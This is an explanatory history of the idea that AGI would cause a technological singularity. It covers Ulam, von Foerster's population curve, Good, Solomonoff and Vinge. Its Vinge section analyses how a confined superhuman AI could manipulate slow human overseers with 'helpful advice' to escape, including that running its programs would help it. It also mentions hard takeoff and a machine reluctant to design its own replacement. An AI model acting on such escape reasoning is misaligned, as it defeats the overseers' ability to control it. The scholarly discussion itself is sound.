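# Artificial general intelligence as the expected cause of a technological singularity, and the idea of a post-human future

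## What the claim says and the words it uses

Writers variously define the technological singularity as a supposed turning point in history when technical progress becomes extremely fast, when machines far surpass human minds, or when the future becomes impossible to foresee. Many who expect a singularity think artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause it. AGI is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people can. That work includes designing machines, so an AGI could do that too. Proponents argue that its designs would soon lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. A post-human future would follow, in which humans as they are now no longer lead or make the decisions.

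### The claim in four steps

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. Engineers build a machine with human-level generality.
2. That machine, probably in many copies, does the research that produces its successors.
3. Progress speeds up from one successor to the next, until superintelligence exists.
4. Humans stop being the beings who shape events.

Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. If this loop compresses years of advances into months or less, they call the result an "intelligence explosion".

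No step follows from the earlier ones by logic alone. For example, a general machine might exist but do little AI research, because it costs more per hour than the researchers it would replace, or because its owners or a government forbid the work. It might also match most people at most tasks without matching the specialists who build AI systems.

Even if machines take over the research, progress may stay steady, because later improvements can be harder to find than earlier ones. If a new machine works twice as fast as the old one but the next improvement takes twice as much work, that improvement will take just as long as the last one did. Progress could also speed up for a while and then flatten out well short of superintelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines will approach human intelligence,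 but disputes the growth that others expect to follow.

"Speeding up" can mean that the amount gained each year rises or that the percentage growth rate rises. A quantity that doubles every two years speeds up only in the first sense, and it takes twenty years to grow about a thousandfold. Thorstad notes that most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume faster growth than this, typically with a rising percentage rate.

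Finally, superintelligence might exist while humans stayed in control. It might only answer questions, or it might carry out instructions from people who keep the power to switch it off. People might not be able to sustain such an arrangement for long, but the definition of "superintelligence" doesn't rule it out, so the claim that humans would lose control needs a separate argument.

Moderate doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A post-human future could be more likely than that, because it could also come about in other ways. A program that was excellent at AI research but poor at everything else could start the acceleration without being general. Even without superintelligence, people could hand one decision after another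 to fairly ordinary machines until they had few left to make. An objection to one of the steps can therefore defeat this argument for a post-human future without showing that such a future won't happen.

### AGI and superintelligence

The definition of AGI given above covers what a machine can do, not how it works or whether it is conscious. People still disagree about when a machine would meet it, mainly because the phrase "as well as people" is incomplete. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, lists three things it leaves unspecified: which people, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and tools.

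Researchers have filled in the blanks differently:

- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide cognition into ten abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories, and give each a tenth of the marks. A score of 100 per cent means AGI.
- Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They want a profile across ten mental faculties instead of one total. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it.
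- An earlier DeepMind scale, "Levels of AGI", uses skilled adults. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "competent" system reaches their 50th percentile across most tasks, and a "superhuman" one exceeds all humans.
- The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure and asks how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it has not met before.

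These are different quantities, so a system with a huge store of worked answers might do very well on a test of performance and badly on Chollet's.

Some of the trouble comes from confusing breadth with level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares only about breadth can therefore say that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who also wants a high level of ability can say that it has not arrived yet. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that "general" cannot mean matching people, because there are many useful tasks people cannot do. That seems right about the word, but it does little to weaken the four-step claim, which needs a machine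 that can do one particular kind of human work, AI research.

Aguilera Briones observes that whoever defines AGI decides when a company may announce its arrival, and that such an announcement can change valuations and trigger or delay regulation. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or named a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

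Some definitions suit the four-step claim better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level cognition and leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how. A machine with full marks on their scale might be no better than a well-educated adult at designing its successor, and an excellent AI researcher might lose marks because it stored memories badly. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, is closer to what the claim requires. It covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

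"Superintelligence" is also vague, because "greatly exceeds" doesn't specify a margin. The top level of the "Levels of AGI" scale requires only that a system outperform all humans, by any margin. Many writers on the singularity have much more in mind. Thorstad cites one pair who mean at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The multiples are hard to interpret, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence that would give "a thousand times" a definite meaning. The mouse comparison is probably the better guide, because it shows that the less intelligent creature can lack some abilities entirely, such as playing chess.

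### Three things called "singularity"

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Most of the confusion comes from three of them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom labelled in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998). *Verticality* is a time when technology develops extremely fast. *Superintelligence* here means the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

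Any of them could happen without the other two.

If engineers learned to make emulations, which are running software copies of particular human brains, and ran a billion copies of good engineers at ordinary speed, the result would be verticality alone. The copies would produce a great many inventions, but no single emulation would be cleverer than a person, and outsiders could foresee much of the output because the copies would be working on problems that engineers already know about.

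Sandberg offers a simple model of superintelligence without verticality. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, where a is the starting level and b the gain per year. Machines reach the human level at t = (X − a)/b and then surpass it. With X = 100, a = 0 and b = 2, they match humans in year 50 and reach twice the human level in year 100. Progress never accelerates, and anyone who knows a and b can predict when machines will reach the human level. Steady progress could still look like a sudden leap, because people notice differences among minds near their own level more readily than differences far below it.

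The future could become unpredictable without an intelligent machine. Sandberg's list includes a "complexity disaster", in which ever tighter connections make a society more productive but less stable, until a crisis ends the old pattern. People living before the crisis might have no way to tell what would come after it, even if technology had been advancing at an ordinary pace. Strictly, Bostrom's label applies only if knowledge of the later world is impossible to obtain, and this example shows only that people lack it.

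Two of the three could also occur without the third. Bostrom thought that extreme speed and superintelligence might both arrive and leave much of the future predictable. He called the question of whether that would be a singularity purely verbal, but worth settling so that people do not talk past each other. They could easily do so, because bold versions of these ideas conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gives the example of a forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's smooth trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster denies both that superhuman minds make the future unpredictable and that they would make progress run faster than the old trend. AISafety.info, an educational website, reports that researchers who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people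 intend) no longer use the word "singularity" much.

### Kinds of post-human future

"Post-human" is just as broad. People like us no longer run the futures it covers, but those futures may have nothing else in common, and what happens to people in them varies widely.

Humans might die out and leave nothing behind that carries on their projects. This would happen if a machine wrecked the conditions for life and then broke down.

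Machines might instead replace humans. Our species would still die out, perhaps gradually, but a civilisation would continue, with its own science and perhaps its own art. The novelist David Brin (2000) wondered whether we could design such successors to think of themselves as human, or whether we would become obsolete. People who care mainly that intelligence continues would find this outcome more comforting than people who care mainly that those they know survive.

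Humans might become posthumans by altering their genes, joining their minds to machines, or moving into software as emulations. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities or way of life lie far outside the human range. There might then be no ordinary humans left, as after an extinction, even though nobody had been killed. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation is the same person as the brain it copies, so it is harder to say whether everyone would have survived.

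Humans might also live on much as they are while machines make every important decision, as a government does for residents who cannot vote. People could keep their bodies, families and languages, and could be very rich. This future is post-human even if it contains no posthumans. Conversely, a few posthumans could live in a world that ordinary humans still govern.

In a mixed outcome, some people might become emulations while others stayed as they were, with machines in charge of both. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they blundered. If so, some humans would have shaped the whole future once, at the start, and then decided nothing further. This is a borderline case for the claim that humans "stop shaping events", because shaping events could mean either that human values prevail or that living humans keep making the choices.

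### What it would mean to understand such a future

People often add that a post-human future would be unintelligible to us. That can mean that we could not predict it, could not explain it, could not imagine it from the inside, or could not judge whether it was good or bad. These are different claims. A child, for example, may be able to predict when a parent will leave for work without being able to explain what the job involves.

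A seven-year-old whose mother is a tax accountant can predict a good deal, including that her mother will leave at eight and will come home late in the weeks before the filing deadline. The girl cannot explain why the work piles up then, beyond repeating the word "taxes", and she has no idea what it is like to search a ledger for three hours and find the error. But she can partly judge the job. She thinks it is bad in those weeks because her mother is tired and misses bedtime, and she may well be right.

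On another evening her mother is late without warning, and says that a client turned up with a year's receipts in a shoebox. The girl could not have predicted this, but she understands it and can explain it as soon as she is told. She may also know that her mother will bill the client, but be unable to judge whether the bill is fair.

The comparison is too favourable in one respect, because the girl will grow up and could learn accountancy, while unaltered humans might never be able to understand a superintelligence. Still, adults facing a strange future, like the girl, can have some of the four abilities without the others. Bostrom's "unpredictability" concerns only prediction, and a world that nobody could have forecast might make sense once one of its inhabitants explained it. People might predict quite well what posthumans would do without having any idea what posthuman experience is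 like. Anyone can judge a future in which machines kill everybody, even without being able to say how they would do it.

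## From accelerating progress to a machine that designs machines (1950s to 1985)

The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technical progress and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

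This is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and no further detail, and the wording is his own. He names technology in general as the cause and doesn't mention intelligent machines here, although von Neumann had worked on early computers and, as Ulam describes elsewhere in the obituary, was developing a theory of automata when he fell ill.

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes close to every possible value. Taken strictly, the phrase would describe an unpredictable future better than infinitely fast progress, though Ulam may not have meant it so precisely.

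In 1955 von Neumann wrote an essay for Fortune, *Can we survive technology*. Industry had been able to expand into new territory since the eighteenth century, and he considered this room a safety factor that was now running out. He called the environment for technical progress "both undersized and underorganized". He worried that human societies had too much power and too little space, a concern that did not depend on thinking machines.

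### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a model of accelerating world population growth that included a date. In most species, crowding makes individuals compete, which slows growth. The three reasoned that humans might be different because people can communicate and therefore cooperate. A larger population would deal better with natural hazards, so it might grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.

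If the percentage rate rises in proportion to the population N, then

dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N(t) = C/(t₀ − t).

Here t is the year, C is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. This curve is a hyperbola. The authors estimated the exact power of (t₀ − t) by fitting the curve to 24 historical estimates. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that they obtained a power of 0.99, a C of 179 billion and a t₀ of 2026.87, which is in mid-November 2026.

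With a power of exactly 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time. In 1960 about 67 years remained, so the population would double in 33 years, then 17, then 8, with infinitely many doublings before the end of 2026. By contrast, exponential growth never reaches infinity, because each doubling takes as long as the one before.

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen adds that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster did not believe in the catastrophe and was more interested in how a society might regulate itself. The three authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism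 to hold the average family to a little over two children. They also ran their curve backwards for fun, which put the first human, a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

The 1960 formula gives a population of about 53 billion for mid-2023. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives the actual population that year as 8.06 billion.

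Accounts differ on when the population left the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the divergence to the late 1970s, Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, to the 1990s, and Yakovenko to about 2000. Much of the disagreement arises because some accounts compare growth rates and others compare totals. The curve requires growth of about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 2.1 per cent in 1980. Actual growth peaked at roughly 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell, so by the late 1970s it was slower than the curve required. But the total population was above the curve by then and stayed above it until the 1990s. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994. Yakovenko's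 date is later because he fitted a new hyperbola to newer data, which moved the blow-up to 2030.

The formula gave good totals for more than thirty years after its publication and then failed completely. Its close fit to past data had not indicated that it would fail. One reason is that a single smooth curve covered two different periods. Yakovenko finds that a hyperbola this steep fits only from about 1700, when growth sped up, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. A curve with much slower growth fits the earlier millennia.

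Another reason is that the loop broke when richer and healthier people chose to have fewer children, even though technology kept improving. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg summarises, describes this as a shift from fast reproduction to greater investment in each child.

Even without that choice, the population could not have followed the curve to its end, because the curve eventually requires it to double within months, and babies take many years to become parents. Yakovenko argues more generally that hyperbolic growth has to break down once its time scale shrinks to about a human lifespan. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola by simplifying a more general growth equation. The simplification is accurate only while population has a small effect on the growth rate. Close to the blow-up that effect is large, so the famous date came from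 the least reliable part of the curve.

The same caution applies to Yakovenko's own forecast, which is also a curve chosen because it fits. He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. United Nations demographers, who model births and deaths by age, projected in 2024 that the population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion.

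Sandberg warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing a model merely because it contains an infinity. Such a model can describe growth accurately for a while and then stop applying. Something has to change before the blow-up date, but the curve doesn't show what. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observe that hyperbolic growth has since returned as a hypothesis about software. In this version, machines do the research instead of people, and copying a program takes far less time than raising a child.

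### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing (1951) had already argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, that thinking machines would soon surpass humans and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He imagined the machines improving their thinking by talking to one another, but his argument did not depend on their designing better machines.

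The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied that step in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby and then, for slightly more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

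In 1962, the predicted explosion was in science. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) applied the word "explosion" to intelligence and presented the idea as an argument.

Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He called his paper speculative and offered no blueprint for building one. His definition compares the machine with people one at a time, but large teams design computers, so a machine that beat every designer individually might still get less done than all of them together.

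Good then pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at that too. This follows from the definition if "design" means only the thinking. But engineers also have to manufacture and test a new computer, and even a brilliant designer may wait months for a factory to build it.

Good concluded that the machine could design still better machines, that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

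"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine better than people at design could presumably produce whatever they could have, and sooner, but it could produce something better only if something better is possible. Good had conceded in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet that it did not. One of the editors of that volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Designing the next machine might be one of those problems.

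Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument tacitly repeats the design step, with each machine designing a better one. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how long they take.

Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, the next is 5 per cent better than that, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this endless series surpasses its designer, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the original. If every successor is instead 10 per cent better than its designer and takes a year to design, ability grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years. If the gain stays at 10 per cent but each design after the first takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many designs fit into two years.

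Only the last of these cases is a blow-up, and Ord shows that a blow-up always requires the generation time, the time that one round of improvement takes, to shrink towards zero. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't require infinite growth, but it does require large gains and short rounds, and Good's premises guarantee neither. His argument needs a further premise, roughly that the machines get better at making improvements at least as fast as further improvements get harder to make. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with explicit premises.

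In 1962 Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good's best-known sentence describes the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention that people need ever make. James Barrat complains on Gizmodo that writers who quote it often omit the condition at the end, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is curious because the machine would already have to be fairly docile before anyone could trust its advice on how to control it. Good argued that such a machine would cause an explosion of intelligence, but he left open whether humans would keep control.

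Barrat says that readers also overlook the paper's opening sentence, where Good claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good's 1962 essay gives some idea of the help he expected. He wrote that properly motivated machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, but that people would need these suggestions partly because of problems the machines had caused, including mass unemployment, and overpopulation once medicine had eliminated disease. Such advice would be useful but far from necessary for survival.

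Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". His argument concerns what would happen once such a machine existed, so the fact that nobody built one by then does not refute it. But the missed date and the earlier guess of 1978 show how little the argument helps predict when the machine will be built. Good's guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

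### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good had not said how fast the intelligence explosion would happen. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) wrote the loop as a pair of equations, the earliest of this kind that Ord cites. Solomonoff had been at Dartmouth College in 1956 when artificial intelligence got its name, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*.

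Solomonoff started from a list of milestones. Researchers would first need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years, and a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but had not devised good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff expected a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science to follow some years after the general theory. Later milestones were machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and then many times that capacity. He avoided the gap in Good's definition by comparing machines with a profession.

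His model describes a feedback loop involving the price of computing, which in 1985 was halving about every four years. Once a machine can do computer science, money spent on hardware buys extra researchers. They make the price of computing fall faster, so the next year's spending buys even more of them. When the artificial researchers match the human ones in capacity, the price halves every two years instead of every four.

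In symbols, c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and equals 1 at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending, on a scale where R = 1 would buy a second community of the same size in one year at starting prices. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A = 0.1733, the value that makes the price halve every four years while c stays at 1. Together these give

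dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

When c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation has the same form as the 1960 population equation, with researchers in place of people. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". By his calculation, it comes after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

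To get a calendar date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 and puts the infinity point around 2036. The calculation depends on somebody knowing by 2025 how to make the hardware think. He added that his ten-million-dollar guess might be three to ten times too low.

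Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Its cost had fallen that way only because engineers moved from one radically new technology to another, such as from vacuum tubes to transistors. He still considered it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

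His own equation makes this look optimistic, because nearly all the growth comes at the end. Two years before the infinity point, the community is only about six times its original size, and it reaches a hundred times its original size only in the last six weeks. The equation would therefore have to hold almost until the infinity point, where it must fail.

The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which costs fall, which ignores duplicated work and the possibility of running out of easy ideas. Solomonoff thought that this assumption, if wrong, underestimated the benefit of adding capacity to a machine. The parts of one large machine could share their ideas in full detail, whereas human scientists have to put theirs into words. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, but he offered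 no measurements to support this.

Good's explosion depends on machines that are cleverer than people, whereas Solomonoff's equations require only machines about as good as human computer scientists, provided that they become numerous and cheap. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion".

Solomonoff also considered how a research community a hundred times larger would affect everyone else. In one year it would produce as much as the previous hundred years had, a period that included relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and large computers. A person might need years to understand any one of these. He hoped the machines would predict the results of using each invention, but he noted that people react to public forecasts, so publishing a forecast can make it false. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published, and in those cases he wanted either a human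 intermediary to choose which one to publish or ethical guidelines for the machine. He also hoped the machines could explain each new technology in a way people would understand, and thought people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain this way.

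## Vinge and the end of the human era (1983 to 1993)

Solomonoff hoped that machines would explain their inventions in terms people could follow. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, doubted that people would be able to follow the explanations. He had met the problem early in his writing career, when the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected his story about a superhumanly intelligent person and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

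In January 1983 Vinge turned this difficulty into a general claim in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the main passage. People would soon create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, and history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought this already affected science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To keep the world intelligible in a story set more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

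Vinge later wrote that his colleagues had a "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. He made the remark in notes he added in 2003 to his main essay on the subject, which *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints.

The writers' trouble is weak evidence that the future cannot be known. A novelist needs characters whose motives readers can follow, but a forecaster might correctly predict that machines will run the economy in 2090 without being able to write a scene set among them.

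### One cause, two effects

Vinge gave the full argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted new ideas about exploring and developing space over the next thousand years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

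The essay joined three ideas: superhuman intelligence as the cause, very fast change as the effect, and a future that nobody can foresee. Vinge found the first in Good and the other two in Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. To Vinge, though, von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, and Good, who had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence, still wrote as if people would use the machine. Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

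For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of new technology that society would never properly absorb. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he added that progress too fast to understand probably wouldn't happen unless something smarter than humans was driving it.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it can mean a place where some regularity breaks down, and from physics, where it suggested to him a place where the rules change profoundly. Unlike Solomonoff's infinity point, his singularity does not require anything to become infinite, and he offered no equation for it.

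Vinge argued for speed by comparing ways of solving problems, and for unknowability by comparing humans with animals. He told Orban that a goldfish could not have understood the 2008 interview. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

### Why progress would speed up

Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Those with less successful variations die or leave fewer offspring, so in Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. A machine could run such trials faster still, and Vinge thought it would surpass us by as much as we surpass other animals.

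Stone Age hunters planning a pit trap could picture the deer walking around it and move the pit to a better spot on a narrow path the same afternoon. The deer may need many generations to evolve a fear of disturbed ground.

But the hunters' plan works only if real deer behave like the imagined ones, and the hunters learned that behavior by watching deer in real time. A machine that thinks quickly may also have to wait for facts. Suppose a project takes nine months of thought and one month of physical tests. Thinking a million times faster would cut the nine months to about 24 seconds, but the tests would still take a month, so the project would finish only about ten times sooner. The gain would be much greater in mathematics or programming, where a machine can check many of its results within the computer.

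Vinge left the speed of the transition open. In his 2003 notes he distinguished a "soft takeoff", which would take decades or perhaps more than a century, from a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control would take a few hundred hours. He told Orban that most of his friends found the fast version terribly unlikely, but that he could imagine it happening in an afternoon. His evidence was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that, as he remembered it, took about 20 minutes to reach nearly every computer it could infect. Because the worm only copied itself, its speed suggests how fast a finished program can spread but is little evidence of how long a machine would need to design a better mind.

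### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster than a human brain "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind, and admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

Even the weak kind would be formidable. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience a year in about 32 seconds and a century in 53 minutes. Vinge guessed that it would "burn out" after a few weeks of outside time, but in three weeks it would experience more than 57,000 years.

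Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

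Escape is harder than it sounds because the masters are so slow. Five years for the prisoner is less than three minutes for them, so they would barely have read the advice by then. If they took one minute to reply, the prisoner would wait almost two years, and if they took a month to act, about 82,000 years. The prisoner would have plenty of time to prepare each message but could send very few before burning out. The escape is more plausible if the masters run whatever program the prisoner sends, because a computer could execute it at once.

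To show that speed alone is not enough for greater intelligence, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life as a dog. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, but the dog would presumably still lack human abilities such as algebra. Vinge added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

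This example shows that some minds lack abilities they could never gain, however long they had, but not that humans are in the dog's position. Humans have writing, mathematics and computers, and can work through a long argument piece by piece, so fewer things may be beyond them given enough time. In 1993 there was no known strongly superhuman mind that could settle the question.

Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity. However, his own argument for acceleration mostly supports the weak kind, because it is about running "what if" trials faster. His claim that we can't know what that world will be like depends on the strong kind, because people could in principle follow what a merely fast mind had done, given enough time and explanation. Vinge needs a link between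 the two, and the natural one is that fast minds would use their extra time to design better ones. He saw no reason why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. As with Good's argument, whether this happens depends on how hard the next design is.

### Four routes

AGI was only one of the causes Vinge considered. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

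- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge was more confident because he saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and any one of them would be enough. But he thought the first three depended heavily on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth did too, indirectly. All four might therefore have failed if hardware had stopped improving.

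Vinge said little about the step from human-level machines to superhuman ones on the first route. He wrote that if people could build human-level machines, there was "little doubt" that they could build superhuman ones soon afterwards. In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he called this step "only a small leap".

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, his name for improving people with computers and networks, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so engineers could add to it without first understanding it. His suggestions ranged from letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to wiring nerves to silicon. He noted that a link carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who would otherwise have to work through menus.

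He had hoped that this route would also be clearly safer, but concluded that he could not say it was. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People are also competitive after millions of years of evolution, and a mind built from scratch might not be.

### Why competition would make it unavoidable

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade such an advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He thought that safety rules inside the machine would fail for a similar reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted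 ones, which buyers and armies would prefer.

This reasoning is strongest for a weapon or product that its owner can control. But Vinge also argued that nobody could confine a superhuman machine or use it as a tool. If he was right, the country that built one first would gain no lasting advantage over its rivals, because it would lose control along with everyone else. Each government would then have reason to prefer that nobody built one. A ban would no longer go against anyone's interests, but it would still be difficult because each government would have to check that the others were complying.

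His essay suggests a reply. The advances before the last one are profitable, and perhaps nobody will know which one is the last. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Competitors could therefore reach the singularity through a series of profitable steps without anyone having chosen it. This is a good argument that stopping would be hard, but to justify "it will", Vinge would also have to show that no agreement to stop could hold at any of those steps, and he only asserted this.

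Vinge thought people would have some influence over how the singularity happened. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that humans set the initial conditions, though it may not be clear which push is right. In the 2003 notes he described the worst case as a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage happening in the last few hours.

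### What Vinge feared and hoped for

Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". He thought humans might become extinct but that other outcomes might be worse, and he again reasoned from the ways people treat animals.

A world run by strongly superhuman minds would still have jobs for minds of about human ability. They might control devices or handle the lower functions of a larger mind. Some might only process signals, and these would be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that we would put them in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

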